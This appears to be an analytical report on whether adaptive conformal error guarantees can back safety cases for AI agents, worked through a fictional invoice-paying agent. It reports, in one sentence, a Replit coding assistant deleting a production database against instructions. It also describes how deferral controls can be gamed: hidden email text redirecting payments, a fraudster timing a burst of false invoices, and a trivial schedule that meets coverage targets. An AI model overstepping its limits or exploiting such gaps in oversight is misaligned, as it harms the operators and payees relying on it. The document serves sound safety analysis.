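# Whether long-run average error guarantees can support safety claims for deployed AI agents

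## The claim to be judged

A long-run average error guarantee is a mathematical assurance that, over a long run of decisions, the fraction a system gets wrong stays near or below a level the operator chose in advance. It does not cover when the errors occur. Statisticians developed such guarantees for forecasts, and researchers now apply them to AI agents, which are programs built around a large language model that carry out tasks such as searching records, changing bookings or paying bills.

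A developer who has such a guarantee may want to use it as evidence in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It applies only to that use and setting. For example, an argument about supplier invoices under 500 euros at one company does not cover payroll, or the same kind of invoices at another company, until someone extends it.

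### Acting and asking

An agent that works alone part of the time needs a rule for when to stop and ask. In the common design, each action the agent proposes gets a confidence score. The agent acts without asking if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise it defers, meaning that it asks a person or hands the decision over.

*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes KnowNo, a planner for robots. A language model reads the user's instruction, proposes possible next actions and scores each for how likely it is to be correct. The planner keeps the actions whose scores exceed a threshold. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks the user to choose.

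A deferred decision may go to a person or to another model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, send it to human review. Their rule for when to act is derived from a budget of wrong actions that the user declares before deployment. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model passes the decision to a larger, more expensive one. Anyone judging a safety claim should ask which kind of deferral the developer means, since a larger model can also be wrong and deferring to it involves no human check.

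Here, an error is an action the agent took without asking that turned out to be wrong. A needless question to a clerk takes time but is not an error, so an agent that defers every decision has an error rate of zero. An error rate therefore means little without the deferral rate. If the clerk gives a wrong answer, that isn't counted either. A wrong action is counted only when a person or program recognises it as wrong. Samani and Atkeson recount a test in which GPT-4 judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks and accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones. An error log based on those judgments would have contained only 7 of the 45 invalid plans, plus one valid plan that GPT-4 wrongly rejected.

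### Why a fixed threshold goes wrong

The simplest way to choose a threshold is to set it once, using past cases with known answers. The developer picks the setting at which the share of mistakes in those cases would have been acceptable. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, does this with a provable error guarantee. For each case, the method returns a set of candidate answers, and a miss is a set that omits the right one. The actions that KnowNo keeps are such a set, so the robot acts wrongly on its own only when the set omits the right action. If the new cases resemble the old ones so closely that their order carries no information, a condition called exchangeability, the chance of a miss on a new case stays at the chosen level.

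But inputs change, and so do the systems that process them. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) tested a small language model on multiple-choice questions with ten options, with a target of 10% misses. When the questions switched to philosophy, a fixed threshold missed 48.6% of the time, while a threshold that kept adjusting missed 10.7%. The adjusting threshold did this by keeping more options in its sets, an average of 8.89 of the ten, against 5.65 for the fixed threshold. With sets of that size, an agent that acts only when a single option remains could have acted on at most one question in eight. Misses also rose, to 16.4%, when a weaker model was swapped in and the threshold calibrated for its predecessor was kept, while calibration on fresh data held them at 9.9%. These results come from replaying stored scores from models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, so the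 size of the gaps is a poor guide to a current agent, although the mechanism does not depend on model size.

A stale threshold can also be too cautious. *Green SARC* (2026) calibrated a threshold on short conversations and deployed it on long ones, where it covered 98.8% of cases against a target of 90% and so rejected work unnecessarily. Developers cannot avoid the problem by preparing for change in advance. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) certifies separate thresholds for kinds of change that its designers know about, but it offers only measured failure rates for unforeseen changes, because certifying a threshold for those is impossible.

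The best-known method that keeps adjusting its threshold is adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). It tightens the threshold after each error and loosens it after each success. The operator sets a target rate, α, which is the long-run fraction of errors to allow. Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on forecasts of stock market volatility, and it did well on all 12 stocks they examined. They showed four of these stocks, on which a fixed setting clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. They measured the hit rate over windows of 500 trading days, so the results show only that ACI did well on average. *CAS* (2026) applies ACI to language-model search agents whose behaviour keeps changing.

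### The payments agent

This report uses one example throughout. A company runs an agent that reads incoming invoices, works out whom to pay and how much, then either makes the payment or asks a clerk. It handles 60 payments an hour around the clock, or 525,600 a year. The operator uses an adaptive method with a target error rate of 0.1%, which allows about 526 wrong payments a year, or roughly ten a week.

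The company and its figures are fictional, but the setting is plausible. *Agentic Payments* (2026), from Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, describes agents that trigger payments within a mandate, without fresh human approval. It says their market share is small and most of the products are at an early stage, and it lists wrong decisions and herd behaviour among similar agents as risks. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that Ant International has launched a business account from which agents can move money under set permissions. But PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four of the largest American banks let customers' outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own.

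Wrong payments are also a realistic error. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through simulated customer service work and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for all of them. The newest models committed far fewer violations overall, and severe ones were rare.

The 0.1% in the example is a share of all payments the agent handles, including those it passes to the clerk. If the clerk takes a fifth of them, the agent makes 420,480 payments alone, and 526 errors among those is 0.125%. If the clerk takes nine tenths, the same 526 errors are 1% of the payments the agent made alone. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) warns that a bound on the share of errors among all cases does not yield a bound on the share among actions taken, and it classes ACI with the methods that control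 the share among all cases. A safety claim should therefore specify the denominator of its error rate.

### Three readings of "0.1%"

People who hear that the payments agent has a guaranteed error rate of 0.1% may take it in any of three ways:

- **Long-run share:** 0.1% of actions are wrong over time.
- **Single-action chance:** this action has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.
- **Yearly chance of serious failure:** the chance of any serious failure this year is 0.1%.

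An adaptive method guarantees only the long-run error rate, and very different years can have the same rate. In one year, the agent makes one or two wrong payments a day, and the accounts department catches them at reconciliation. In another, it makes none for months, then gets every payment wrong for just under nine hours after a supplier database becomes corrupted. Both years end with 526 errors. How much an adjusting threshold would shorten such a run depends on how fast the threshold moves and how soon anyone discovers the errors, so it can't be determined from the 0.1% figure alone.

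A clerk looking at an invoice would like to know the chance that this particular payment is wrong, which does not follow from the long-run share of errors. Suppose 1% of payments, 5,256 a year, go to recipients the company has never paid before, and all the errors occur among them. A payment to a new recipient then has a 10% chance of being wrong and any other payment has none, but the average error rate is still 0.1%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect within a single command. Its example is also an agent that pays invoices, where hidden text in an email could redirect the money. In the paper's test data, the fields that determine where an action goes make up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% limit averaged over every field can permit a failure rate of about 8% in those fields.

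Better confidence scores narrow this gap but don't close it. Rabanser and colleagues call an agent calibrated when its stated confidence matches its record, so that actions with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time. That is also an average, taken over all the actions that share a score. Even the fixed-threshold theorem, which gives a probability, applies to a case drawn at random from the same population as the calibration data, and Dubey and Huo state that their coverage does not hold for each individual question. Gibbs and Candès recover an approximate probability at most time steps, but only by adding conditions, including that the inputs change slowly.

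The yearly chance of serious failure is further away still. For any error at all the answer is plain, since the operator should expect hundreds. For a serious one, the calculation needs a number that the guarantee does not contain: the fraction of errors that are serious. Suppose it is one in a thousand. The expected number of serious errors is then 0.526 a year, and if they strike independently of one another the chance of at least one is

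$$1 - e^{-0.526} \approx 0.41.$$

So the agent meets its 0.1% target but still has a 41% chance of a serious failure within the year. That chance falls to 0.1% only if no more than about one error in 526,000 is serious. A hard limit that caps every payment at a small sum, for instance, might make serious errors that rare, but then the evidence for the safety claim would be the cap, not the error rate. Safety standards for industrial equipment limit dangerous failures specifically, for example through safety integrity levels. Comparing an overall error rate with those limits requires assumptions such as what share of errors are serious.

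### The question

What can a developer or regulator conclude from a long-run average error guarantee when a single failure, or many at once, could cause serious harm?

The argument for relying on a long-run average error guarantee is that it requires no assumption about how the data arise. New suppliers, new kinds of fraud or a change of model can each void a certificate that depends on stable inputs, but the adaptive method still brings the average error back to its target, provided the operator learns which payments were wrong. The objection is that the average doesn't show when errors happen or how much damage each one does.

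Khosravi and Huo illustrate the problem of timing with a hospital that uses an AI assistant for clinical questions. The contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check, and an early cluster of failures breaches it whatever happens afterwards because, as they write, "averages cannot retire an incident that has already occurred". Their argument is strongest where the obligation applies at every moment, as it does here. An average is more useful to a company that settles payment errors with its suppliers once a quarter.

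Even when errors are spread out evenly, an average error rate doesn't show how severe they are. Samani and Atkeson point out that an estimate of a model's average error hides errors that are large and rare. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still have a good average. They also describe an incident in which an AI coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. An error count would give that deletion the same weight as a duplicate payment of twelve euros that the supplier returns the next morning.

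## What the long-run theorem promises

The proof behind adaptive conformal inference is short enough to follow in full. It gives a definite number of errors to plan for, and it shows how close together those errors can occur and what the operator must supply for the number to mean anything.

### The update and the bound

ACI keeps one number, α(t), which sets how permissive the agent is at decision t. At 0 the agent always asks, and at 1 it always acts. In between, a higher setting means that the agent needs less confidence to act alone. After each decision, Gibbs and Candès adjust the setting by

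$$\alpha(t+1) = \alpha(t) + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}(t)),$$

where α is the target rate, γ is the step size, and err(t) is 1 if the decision was an error and 0 if it wasn't. A deferral counts as 0, just like a correct payment. For the payments agent α is 0.001, and suppose the operator chooses γ = 0.01. An error then lowers the setting by 0.00999, while any other decision raises it by 0.00001. Making up for one error takes 999 decisions without another, or nearly 17 hours at 60 payments an hour.

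The setting never drops below −γ. When it is negative, the agent asks about everything, makes no errors, and the setting rises. It can therefore fall only from 0 or above, and each step is shorter than γ. A similar argument gives an upper bound in forecasting, for which Gibbs and Candès designed the method. When the setting is above 1, the forecaster's set of candidate answers is empty, so the forecaster must miss and the setting falls. In forecasting, the setting therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

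Now add up the updates over T decisions. If N(T) is the number of errors so far, the intermediate settings cancel and leave

$$\alpha(T+1) = \alpha(1) + \gamma\,(\alpha T - N(T)).$$

Solving for the error rate gives

$$\frac{N(T)}{T} - \alpha = \frac{\alpha(1) - \alpha(T+1)}{\gamma T},$$

and since α(T+1) lies between −γ and 1 + γ,

$$\left|\frac{N(T)}{T} - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha(1),\,1-\alpha(1)) + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

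This argument doesn't depend on where the invoices come from, so the bound holds even if a fraudster designs them. The bound covers only an average because a useful guarantee for the next single case is impossible when the data may change arbitrarily, as *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) points out. Researchers therefore settle for coverage over time.

If the payments agent starts at α(1) = 0.001, the right-hand side is 100.9/T. Over a year, that allows between 425 and 626 errors, against a target of 526. Over a single day, the margin is 7 percentage points, seventy times the target. The margin takes ten weeks to shrink to the size of the target. Gibbs and Candès argue that no one can improve much on this bound without assumptions about how good the initial setting is.

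A safety claim needs only the upper limit, though, and that can be far tighter. Errors run ahead of the target only when the setting has fallen, and from 0.001 it has little room to fall:

$$N(T) \le \alpha T + \frac{\alpha(1) + \gamma}{\gamma} = 0.001\,T + 1.1.$$

*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) derives a similar limit for ACI started at its target. The error count never exceeds the whole-number part of αT by more than ⌈α/γ + 1 − α⌉, which is 2 for this agent. A developer who starts the agent cautiously can therefore claim a stronger guarantee than the published two-sided bound gives. Starting it at 1, so that it acts on everything from the first day, adds about 101 errors to the allowance instead of 1.1.

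### What the operator has to supply

The proof uses three facts about the deployment: the operator records every error, the record arrives before the next decision, and an agent that defers everything makes no errors.

If some errors go unnoticed, the theorem limits only the ones that someone finds. Suppose the accounts department catches half of the wrong payments. The recorded rate can then be 0.1% while the true rate is 0.2%, or about 1,050 wrong payments a year. If the checker catches only 7 errors in 45, as GPT-4 did on the block-rearranging plans, the true rate could be 0.64%. The update also treats each unnoticed error as a success and raises the setting, so an agent whose errors nobody sees becomes steadily more willing to act.

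Records of outcomes may be incomplete. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies systems that learn an outcome only when they spend resources to look it up. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses the case where an operator may be unable to track every prediction whose outcome is pending, so some outcomes are lost. It presents a policy for choosing which predictions to track. Each paper's proofs apply to its own method, so they give no guarantee to a developer who runs plain ACI on partial records.

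In forecasting, full deferral is always safe because a set that contains every possible answer cannot miss. For an agent, its safety depends on how the system is built. The agent must be unable to pay anyone while its setting is below 0. If payments it queued earlier still go out, or if it can reach the bank by a route that skips the confidence check, errors continue, the setting keeps falling and the bound fails. Someone must also be available to answer. Full deferral sends the clerk 60 invoices an hour, day and night, and if the company lets unanswered invoices go through after an hour, full deferral is no longer safe. For some agents, waiting is itself dangerous, so they lack the safe state that the theorem requires.

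### A target with two sides

In forecasting, ACI adjusts the miss rate toward the target whether it is too high or too low. When misses are too rare, ACI narrows its ranges, because a forecaster who never misses is probably giving ranges too wide to be useful.

*Green SARC*, the tool mentioned earlier for its fixed threshold, shows the effect. It predicts how many tokens an agent's next step will use and blocks steps that might exceed the budget. A miss is a step that uses more than the predicted limit. ACI with a step size of 0.02 lowered coverage from 98.8% to the 90% target, so the miss rate rose from 1.2% to 10.0%. That was an improvement for this tool because it had been overcautious, but anyone who reads "ACI restored the guarantee" in a safety claim should check whether the error rate rose or fell.

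A deferring agent behaves differently at the top of the range. Above 1, a forecaster's set is empty and a miss is certain, but an agent that acts on everything may still be right every time. Nothing then pulls the setting back, so the upper half of the proof fails, and with it the lower limit on errors. What survives is

$$\frac{N(T)}{T} \le \alpha + \frac{\alpha(1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

That is the half a safety claim needs, but the tendency to loosen remains. Suppose the payments agent with a fixed threshold makes errors in 0.02% of payments, about 105 a year. If the operator installs ACI with a target of 0.1%, the setting climbs and the clerk sees fewer invoices. If the agent gets enough of the invoices that no longer reach the clerk wrong, errors rise towards 526 a year. Similarly, a better model mostly reduces the number of questions to the clerk. It reduces errors only once the agent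 would stay below the target without asking. An operator who wants errors to fall as the model improves has to lower α by hand.

### How many errors can come in a row

The setting of a deferring agent can rise without limit, so a developer has to decide whether to cap it at 1. The original algorithm works without a cap because forced misses bring the setting back down.

In the capped version, an agent that has been doing well might have a setting of 1 when a supplier database becomes corrupted and every payment starts going to the wrong account. Each error lowers the setting by 0.00999, so it is 0.001 after 100 errors and below 0 after 101, at which point the agent asks about everything. At 60 payments an hour, this takes an hour and 41 minutes.

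This is the worst case. The threshold tightens as the setting falls, so if the agent were unsure about the corrupted accounts, it would start asking sooner. But it has no reason to be unsure when the account number on file matches the one it is about to use. The theorem does not show whether deployed agents fail in such runs, which is an empirical question.

Without a cap, the allowance grows with every success. A million correct decisions, not quite two years of work, raise the setting by 10. The guarantee then permits about 1,000 consecutive errors, or nearly 17 hours of wrong payments, because the agent does not have to ask until they have used up the whole surplus. An uncapped controller permits the bad year described earlier, with no errors for months and then 526 in under nine hours, even when every error is reported immediately.

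A cap at 1 does no harm to the upper limit on errors, since it only throws away unused allowance, and it adds a limit on every stretch of time. Summing the updates over any k consecutive decisions shows that at most

$$\alpha k + \frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma}$$

of them are errors. For the payments agent that is 102 in any day and 111 in any week.

Clipping the setting at the bottom destroys the guarantee, although it looks just as harmless. Suppose a programmer stops the setting from going below 0. After an error, the agent defers once and the setting rises to 0.00001. If the agent is confident enough, it may then act and err again. That error lowers the setting only to 0, so the agent again defers just once. In the worst case, every second payment is wrong, indefinitely. Someone reviewing a claim based on ACI should therefore check how the code handles both ends of the range.

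The step size determines how long a run of errors can last under the cap:

| Step size γ | Errors in a row from a setting of 1 | Time at 60 payments an hour | Clean decisions needed to climb from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 11 minutes | 10,000 (7 days) |
| 0.01 | 101 | 1 hour 41 minutes | 100,000 (69 days) |
| 0.005 | 201 | 3 hours 21 minutes | 200,000 (139 days) |
| 0.001 | 1,002 | 16 hours 42 minutes | 1,000,000 (694 days) |

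Gibbs and Candès used a step size γ of 0.005 in their experiments. They warn that larger steps make the setting more volatile and may make the method swing between too much caution and too little. With γ = 0.1, a single error makes the payments agent defer everything unless its setting was already above about 0.1. A larger step therefore shortens the worst-case burst of errors but causes more interruptions for the clerk after isolated mistakes.

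A stricter rule on the total would not prevent bursts either. Liu studies a hard quota, under which the number of errors up to any time t may not exceed αt. The payments agent would have to ask about its first 999 invoices, because the quota allows no errors until the thousandth. But Liu notes that the quota doesn't limit errors within a rolling window. After a million error-free payments, it permits 1,000 errors in a row, just as uncapped ACI does. This matters when someone causes the errors deliberately. A fraudster who understands the rule can't push the total above its limit, but can wait until the allowance is large and then send all the false invoices at once.

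### Late reports

So far we have assumed that the operator learns of each error before the next payment. In practice, the accounts department may not find a wrong payment until the next day's reconciliation, or until a supplier complains. If reports arrive D decisions late, the agent makes D more decisions after the error that should have stopped it. In the worst case all of those are wrong too, which adds about D errors to the burst. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) describes this effect as overshoot, because several predictions go out before anyone can observe the result of the last adjustment.

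The formal results agree. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) extends its guarantees to outcomes that arrive up to D rounds late. This delay multiplies the single-step terms, γα and γ(1 − α), by D. Dividing the second term by γ, as in the proof above, gives D(1 − α), which is almost exactly D errors.

With daily reconciliation, D is 1,440. The capped payments agent could then make 101 + 1,440 = 1,541 wrong payments before it first defers, nearly three years' worth at the target rate. Once all the reports are in, its setting is about −14.4, and at 0.00001 per decision it needs 1.44 million decisions to return to 0. To meet the long-run guarantee, the agent would have to ask the clerk about every invoice for 2.7 years. No company would accept that, so its staff would fix the database and reset the agent. The reset gives the agent a new error allowance without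 making it compensate for its earlier errors. A claim about the long-run average should therefore state who may reset the controller and whether the error count carries over.

The error allowance also depends on how the software handles delay. In one common arrangement, the setting for each decision depends only on the decision made a fixed number of steps, τ, earlier. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that this amounts to τ separate copies of ACI taking turns, each with its own setting. The average still converges, but the error allowance grows roughly τ-fold. With reports an hour late, one shared setting permits a burst of about 161 wrong payments under the cap. Sixty copies taking turns permit 101 each, or 6,060 in total, which is more than four days of uninterrupted errors. El Halabi and Brandt's simulations also suggest that how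 much a delay matters depends on how long past results remain informative. Feedback that arrives a day late may be good enough if supplier data change every few months, but useless against a fraud that lasts an afternoon.

### Meeting the target without being reliable

Developers sometimes cite only the theorem's limit, which says that as T grows, the average error rate converges to the target or, for a deferring agent, ends up no higher than the target. This limit is much weaker than the finite-T bound, because any finite number of errors divided by a growing T goes to zero. If the payments agent got 10,000 of its first week's 10,080 payments wrong and never erred again, its average error rate would fall to 0.1% after 19 years and keep falling. A claim about the infinite average is therefore compatible with any record the agent could produce during its working life. A safety claim should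 quote the finite bound, with the values of α(1), γ and T filled in.

A system can comply perfectly at every finite time without any skill. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a "Trivial Predictor" as a baseline for testing coverage measures. It ignores the data and alternates on a fixed schedule between sets that contain everything and sets that contain nothing, so its coverage returns to the target at the end of every cycle. Similarly, a deferring agent could ask about 999 invoices, pay the thousandth without looking at its confidence score, and repeat. It would never make more than one error per thousand decisions, even if every payment it made alone was wrong. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) concludes more generally that reaching the long-run frequency does not ensure reliable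 coverage at any individual time.

ACI responds to outcomes, so it is better than a fixed schedule, but a milder version of the same objection applies. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2023) repeat a criticism that Bastani and colleagues made the year before, that ACI may hit its target average simply by reacting to past mistakes. It would do this by swinging between settings that are too loose and too strict, so that the deviations cancel. Gibbs and Candès propose a method that tunes its own step size and present evidence that it avoids these swings.

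Measuring the worst stretch instead of the whole record can reveal the problem. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports how far the miss rate strayed from a 10% target in the worst window of 20 forecasts. Across 4,227 daily time series, the best of the paper's methods missed between 12.5% and 13.3% of the time overall. In the worst window, its miss rate was off target by an average of 17 to 24 percentage points, depending on the underlying forecasting model. Chance explains part of that, since a window of 20 should contain only two misses and a few extra make a large difference. But the method was built to control short stretches, and it still had periods far worse than its overall rate.

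### The cost of a tight average

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that, beyond a certain point, holding the long-run average error closer to its target makes a method less accurate from moment to moment, even when each case is an independent draw from one unchanging source.

They compare a method with an ideal one whose chance of a miss is exactly α at every step, and add up over T steps how far the method's own chance of a miss is from α. Learning from past data already makes this total grow like √T. Gui and colleagues then require the average error to stay within a margin of order T^(−β) around α, for every T and every possible sequence of data. The smallest total that any method can guarantee is of order

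$$T^{\max(1/2,\ \beta)}.$$

Up to β = 1/2, the requirement doesn't affect the total's growth rate, which remains of order √T. For larger β, the requirement determines the growth rate. ACI with a constant step size keeps the average within a margin of order 1/T, which corresponds to β = 1. The total then grows in proportion to T, so the chance of an error at a given moment never stabilizes, however long the system runs.

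The reason is ordinary luck. If the payments agent had exactly a 0.1% chance of error on each payment, independently, it would average 526 errors a year, with a standard deviation of about 23. ACI, started cautiously, never allows more than 1.1 errors above the target. It can keep the count that close only by responding to bad luck as if something had gone wrong. After one unlucky error, an agent at a setting of 0.001 passes about the next 900 invoices to the clerk, though neither the invoices nor the model has changed. After a lucky spell, it acts on invoices it should have passed to the clerk.

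Some of this comes from ACI rather than from the requirement. Gui and colleagues propose keeping an ordinary calibrated threshold and intervening only when the next outcome could break the limit. Their method achieves the best possible rate. ACI with shrinking steps has a total of order T^((1+β)/2) under conditions on the scores, so at β = 1/2 the exponent is 3/4 instead of 1/2. In their simulations, 500 runs of 250,000 steps each, ACI accumulated deviations faster at every level of strictness they compared. But their method also intervenes when misses become too rare, by issuing an empty set to force a miss, and a payments agent should not make errors on purpose.

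Gui and colleagues treat separate upper and lower limits, and find that the looser of the two determines the rate. An agent that needs only an upper limit can stay slightly more cautious than its target and build up a reserve to absorb bad luck. Liu's results suggest that enforcing a hard quota requires only modestly larger prediction sets. Under suitable conditions, the extra set size needed to stay within the quota at all times grows only like T^(1/3) in expectation, and more slowly if the operator cares only about a known end date. On California housing data, ordinary ACI broke the quota in every run, by up to 12 errors. A guard that issued the full set whenever another miss could break the quota removed all the violations and made the prediction intervals 2.9% to 4.1% longer on average. However, a later burst of errors can use up the reserve all at once, so an operator who wants a strict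 upper limit without making the sets much larger should also limit how large the reserve can grow.

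## Sorting harms into those that can be averaged and those that cannot

The bounds on ACI limit how many errors an agent makes, but a safety claim is about harm. Multiplying the number of errors by the harm each one does gives a sensible total for some kinds of harm and a misleading one for others. Three questions separate them:

1. Does the harm add up, so that ten errors do ten times the harm of one, however close together they come?
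2. Is there a limit on the harm that one error can do?
3. Can someone undo the harm, or make it good with money?

If all three answers are yes, the average error rate times the harm per error is a meaningful measure of safety. Suppose the bank rejects any payment above 500 euros from the payments agent, and the company can recover or replace any misdirected money. An agent that starts at its target and learns of each error promptly makes at most 526 errors in a year, so it can misdirect at most 526 × 500 = 263,000 euros. The company doesn't have to predict which invoices will arrive, because the error bound holds for any invoices and the bank enforces the payment limit.

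The likely cost is much lower. If a wrong payment costs 20 euros on average in staff time and fees, the year's errors cost 10,520 euros. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that average, and a fraudster can make every error cost 500 euros. A developer can therefore present the 263,000 euros as a guarantee, but needs separate evidence to support the 10,520-euro estimate.

### The case for averages

Public policy already relies on expected harm, even when the harm is death. Under the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with the values that took effect in March 2026, analysts value each expected death avoided at $14.2 million. If a new rule removes a 1-in-100,000 risk of death for each of a million drivers, it prevents ten expected deaths, a benefit they value at $142 million. *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration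 Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) sets out the average crash costs that the US regulator of trucks and buses uses to weigh its own rules. Anyone who rejects averages for AI agents on principle therefore has to explain why regulators can use them for road safety.

These analysts average in advance, over everything that might happen, to decide whether a rule is worth its cost, whereas ACI averages over what has already happened and makes up for each error with later caution. That works for a company that can recover small losses, but not for a patient who has died from a wrong dose. A policymaker can still include such a death in an expected total, using a probability that ACI does not provide, although some regulators set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once.

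### What insurance can spread

Insurance offers a second argument for averages. A company can't be sure of an average year, but an insurer with thousands of clients comes close to one, so each client can exchange an uncertain loss for a fixed premium. If n clients have independent losses with standard deviation σ, the average loss per client has a standard deviation of only σ/√n. If every pair of losses has correlation ρ, it is

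$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

With 10,000 independent clients, the standard deviation of the average harm is 1% of σ, the standard deviation for a single client. If harms to different clients have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, it is about 32% of σ, and adding more clients hardly reduces it.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for a system that warns drivers of danger. About 30 recorded dangerous situations are enough to set a fixed warning threshold that guarantees the system will miss no more than 5% of such situations. The guarantee covers each situation separately and allows the misses to coincide. Luo and colleagues argue that this is good enough for a single driver, who will rarely be in more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. For users who can't accept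 simultaneous failures, they suggest financial tools such as insurance.

Suppose the fleet meets 1,000 dangerous situations and the system has a 5% chance of missing each one. The expected number of misses is 50, whether or not the misses are related. If they are independent, the total will usually be between 36 and 64. If they all have the same cause, there is a 5% chance that the system misses all 1,000. Luo and colleagues found little correlation between failures in two real driving datasets, but recordings of everyday traffic are weak evidence about a faulty update that reaches every car at once.

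An insurer that covers the fleet takes on the same risk, and it may also insure other companies that use the same software. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) explains that pooling assumes losses are bounded and roughly independent. AI losses are neither, because thousands of unrelated companies run the same few models. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not a thousand losses at once from a failure further up the supply chain (Tom's Hardware, *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*). Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (2026) describes a report Kalinich co-wrote, which includes a scenario, not a forecast, of about $100 billion in direct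 losses from one severe AI event. The report comes from a firm that sells insurance for AI agents.

Insurers sort risks by criteria similar to the three questions above. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry think tank, checked generative AI against nine standard criteria of insurability. The main problems it found were excessive maximum losses, large average losses and insurers' lack of information about their clients' AI. In a white paper, Privcore classifies harms from generative AI by the number, size and correlation of claims. It expects insurers to cover two of its four classes, but warns that claims that are numerous, large and highly correlated may be uninsurable.

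For the payments agent, insurance is a reasonable way to cover small losses if the company has a policy that covers them. Rosanes reports an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from policies not designed for them. CSIS reports that state regulators in the United States have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage, and that cover for lost financial assets requires a separate crime policy, which most companies don't have. A developer who cites insurance in a safety case should therefore show that the policy covers money the agent sends to the wrong place. Even a policy that does so can't remedy a death, because the insurer only pays money.

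### Harm without a limit

Without a limit on the harm from one error, the average harm per error may be unknown or infinite. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can either abstain, which always scores 0, or act, which scores at most 1 but has no lower limit. The score for acting may fall steadily with the distance x between the current case and familiar ones, for example as 1 − Lx, where L is the rate of decline. If very unfamiliar cases are common enough that the average distance is infinite, the expected loss from acting is infinite too. If the agent then acts on its first case without checking how unfamiliar it is, that one decision has an infinite expected loss, which no amount of later success can offset. A low error rate doesn't help, because an infinite average harm per error multiplied by an error rate of even 0.1% is still infinite.

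No company can lose an infinite amount of money, but a similar practical problem arises when a few huge losses dominate the average. CSIS describes two cases involving false statements by AI systems. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812 Canadian dollars after the airline's chatbot misled a passenger, and a solar company is suing Google for $110 million over statements in its AI-written search summaries. The lawsuit may fail, but an analyst who had seen only cases like Air Canada's would have set the cost per error far too low.

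An operator can turn an unlimited harm into a limited one, but the limit must work even when the agent is wrong. An instruction to pay only invoices under 500 euros fails if the agent misreads 49,900 euros as 499 when checking the invoice and then pays the full amount. The same limit set at the bank would block that payment, but it limits only the payment itself. The fine for an illegal payment of 80 euros could be many times larger than any sum the agent can send.

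### When errors pile up

Some errors are harmless one at a time but dangerous together. Suppose that a wrong payment averages 300 euros, that the supplier returns it after two weeks, and that the company keeps a cash reserve of 75,000 euros. If the errors are spread evenly over the year, about 20 wrong payments, or 6,000 euros, are outstanding at any time, and the reserve easily covers them. In the bad year described earlier, the total misdirected is the same, but all 526 errors occur in under nine hours, so 157,800 euros are missing at once. The company is then 82,800 euros short and may be unable to pay its staff.

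Limited staff time has a similar effect. If the accounts department can recall 20 payments a day and the receiving banks accept recalls for five days, it can recover 100 of the 526 payments in time. The other 426 may be lost for good, although staff could have recovered any one of them on its own. Whether staff can undo an error therefore depends on how many other errors need attention that week, so the three questions apply to the largest plausible burst as well as to a single error.

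With a capped setting and immediate error reports, the finite bounds on ACI limit the agent to 121 errors in any two weeks. Even if each error is for the full 500 euros, at most 60,500 euros are missing at once, which the reserve covers. With daily reconciliation, the agent can make up to 1,541 errors, or 770,500 euros, more than ten times the reserve. The company would then need faster reports, a limit on total daily payments or a much larger reserve.

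### When one failure is final

For harm that no one can undo, the important figure is the chance that it ever happens. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call any irreparable harm a catastrophe, which includes serious medical errors as well as disasters on the scale of a society. In each round of their model, an agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μ(t) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds is the product

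$$\mu(1)\,\mu(2)\cdots\mu(T).$$

This follows from the definition of conditional probability, so the rounds need not be independent.

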